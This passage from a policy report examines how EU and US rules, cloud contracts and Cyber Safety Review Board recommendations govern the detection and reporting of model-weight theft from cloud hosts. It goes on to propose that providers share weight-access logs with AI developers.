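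A provider must report an incident if a "suspectedly malicious action" compromises the confidentiality of data related to its service. This rule applies however many customers are affected, so the theft of one developer's weights should qualify. An accidental exposure must affect more than 5 per cent of the service's EU users or more than one million of them, whichever is smaller. A provider that accidentally exposed one developer's weights might therefore not have to report this unless someone took them.

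The regulation also covers incidents that could lead to the theft of trade secrets, but only secrets "of the relevant entity", meaning the provider. If an intruder nearly stole Gemini from Google's cloud, Google might have to report this because Gemini is its own secret. A near theft of Claude from the same cloud would not meet this test because Claude belongs to Anthropic.

Providers must in principle report serious incidents within 24 hours to the authorities named in each country's law, according to Mayer Brown (2024). The 24 hours start only when the provider has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred, and reaching that certainty could take time. In 2023 Microsoft put off contacting CISA about the email intrusions until it could confirm more details, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

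Article 23 of the directive also requires providers, where appropriate, to notify customers of significant incidents that are likely to harm the service they receive. Copying weights does not interrupt the service, so a provider could conclude that it does not have to tell the developer. A regulator might disagree, but even then the developer would be entitled to a notice, not to the logs.

A developer that already suspects a theft can do more, because the regulation requires providers to give customers and suppliers a way to report suspicious events, assess those reports, and review the appropriate logs. This covers Anthropic both as a customer that rents machines and as a supplier to Bedrock. However, the regulation does not require the provider to show Anthropic what it finds.

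### One theft under three sets of rules

Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights from a host in Frankfurt on 1 March, and the provider confirms the theft on 10 March. The provider must warn the national authority by 11 March. If it tells the developer on 20 March, and the developer has signed the EU Code, the developer must report to the AI Office by 25 March. If the provider never tells the developer, the five-day reporting period may never start.

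| Rule | Whom it binds | Records it requires | Who must hear of a theft | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Registry of copies; alerts on some copying | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 5 days after the developer learns of it |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | No particular logs | California's emergency office, if the theft causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
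| NIS2 | Cloud and data centre companies | Administrator activity, traffic, physical entry and others, where appropriate | National authority; customers in some cases | 24 hours after the provider is reasonably certain |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models as well as provide cloud services, so each could have duties under both AI rules and cloud rules for its own weights. Those duties would not extend to another developer's weights on its machines.

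Courts and police can also make a hosting company hand over records. In June 2023 the US government served legal process on a company whose servers Storm-0558 had rented, and had a copy of a server's disk five days after the State Department's alerts. A developer could ask the police to get records from its cloud provider in the same way, but the developer would first need a reason to suspect a theft.

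### The federal bills in December 2026

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major frontier AI proposals by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, introduced in July, would have required AI developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, with duties that depended on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft,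 would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues describe duties only for AI companies and mention none for a company that merely hosts another's weights. Evaluators working inside a developer could read the developer's logs, but they could see no more of the cloud provider's hypervisor than the developer can. The SAFE AI Act might still affect hosts indirectly. If its safety standards covered the theft of weights, developers would have to obtain suitable promises from their cloud providers.

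No such change is imminent. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The original FRONTIER Act went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it there. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

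A White House body called the SI Force has moved faster, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could ask a developer which logs it receives from its hosts, but Hashim and colleagues do not say whether the audits will cover weight security.

### What the providers' contracts promise

AWS, Microsoft and Google define a reportable incident in much the same way in their standard data-protection terms, as a breach of the provider's own security that exposes customer data. Each promises to notify the customer without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach, but none sets a fixed number of hours. These terms follow EU privacy law, which requires the same notice from companies that handle personal data for others.

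For weights, this promise has several weaknesses. If a thief uses a password stolen from the developer, nobody has breached the provider's security, so no notice is due. Nor is notice due if the provider sees an administrator's session on a host but does not recognise it as a theft, because the provider is then not aware of a breach. The terms are mainly about personal data, so a developer should check whether their definition of customer data includes its weights. On Bedrock, the developer may not be the customer.

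A notice also has to reach someone who will act on it. Some victims of Storm-0558 told the FBI that they had mistaken Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them. The FBI then arranged for officials to notify every account owner it had identified. A developer could avoid this problem by agreeing with its cloud provider in advance on a named contact and a telephone number.

Frontier developers probably have better terms than these because they are among the cloud companies' largest customers. Amazon has said that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic. Powerful customers can also demand detailed logging. The Pentagon's rules on foreign engineers, for example, require providers to log who ran each command on its systems. A developer may have obtained similar logging in a private contract, but outsiders cannot tell.

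### The Board's recommendations and Microsoft's new defaults

After the theft of Microsoft's signing key, the Cyber Safety Review Board proposed a standard that would give AI developers much of the logging they lack. Cloud service providers (CSPs) would log any access to customers' business data, "including access by the CSP itself." Customers could read these logs without paying extra, and providers would keep them for at least six months by default.

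The Board wanted a task force led by CISA to write the standard. It also asked FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, to require similar logs. It wrote that selling detailed security logs as an extra "should stop." But the Board could only make recommendations, and providers did not have to follow them.

The Board recommended keeping access logs much longer for signing keys and the systems that protect them. It said providers should keep these logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards, and perhaps ten years for the most valuable logs. Under this rule, Microsoft would have kept the records for its 2016 key until at least mid-2025, so investigators would still have had those from the 2021 break-in. The same reasoning applies to weights, because a stolen copy stays useful for years.

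In October 2023, before the Board reported, Microsoft began extending the default retention of standard customers' audit logs from 90 to 180 days. Premium customers already had one year of retention, which they could extend to ten. Standard customers also gained detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data that had required a premium subscription, according to Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*.

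According to CISA, Microsoft agreed to turn on the new logs automatically for US federal agencies. In January 2025, CISA published a guide to using the logs to find intruders (CISA, 2025).

These changes would have helped the 2023 victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier intrusions because the British victims did not have the premium logs. But the new logs cover Microsoft 365, the company's email and office software, and would not record someone reading weights from Azure storage.

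None of the three large providers fully meets the Board's proposed standard for stored weights, because customers have to turn on read logging themselves. Google's Access Transparency log comes closest to meeting the standard for access by the provider itself, though it has gaps.

Providers have also been inconsistent in following the Board's advice on disclosure. The Board asked them to give every flaw a number in the public vulnerability catalogue, even when customers had nothing to fix. Microsoft did this for the Entra ID flaw in 2025, but CosmosEscape had no number when Wiz disclosed it in 2026.

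### Sharing logs about weights

RAND's 2024 report recommended keeping all copies of a model's weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. For the strongest protection, it also proposed isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them. Selling a model through several clouds makes these measures harder to apply. The EU Code gives RAND's work some regulatory weight by requiring signatories to tell the AI Office how far their security follows guidance such as RAND's report. The AI Office could use those answers to ask what a developer's cloud hosts record.

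A more modest proposal is for the provider to send the developer a log of access to the developer's weights. A provider could reasonably object to the cost. When Microsoft expanded its logs, it warned customers that their security software might receive up to ten times as much data and advised them to plan for the expense.

A log of weight-file reads would be much smaller than that. Suppose 500 servers load a model each day, each load takes 1,000 requests, and each log entry is one kilobyte. That comes to 500 megabytes a day, or about 180 gigabytes a year, less than a fifth the size of a one-terabyte model. Records of activity on the hosts themselves would take more space, but under NIS2 providers are already expected to log what their administrators do. The extra cost would come mainly from picking out the entries that concern one developer.

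Protecting other customers' privacy is a more serious difficulty. An administrator's session on a shared host may involve several customers, and a full record of it could reveal who they are and what they were running. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023, when the law and its contracts limited what it could tell the US government about victims without their consent. The provider could remove other customers' details before sharing a log entry. If the developer rents whole machines, no other customers share the host, so the problem doesn't arise.

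The logs would also need protection. A list of every server that holds a model's weights would help a thief choose a target, and sending the list to a second company gives the thief another place to find it. The provider could replace server names with codes that only its own staff can look up. A second copy is also useful, because erasing the provider's log would not erase the developer's copy.

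The developer can close much of the gap without receiving every entry. It could give the provider a current list of the machines that hold its weights, and the provider could check each administrator's session against that list. If a session on one of those machines had no matching repair or support request, the provider would send the developer the session's record within 24 hours, without waiting to confirm a theft.
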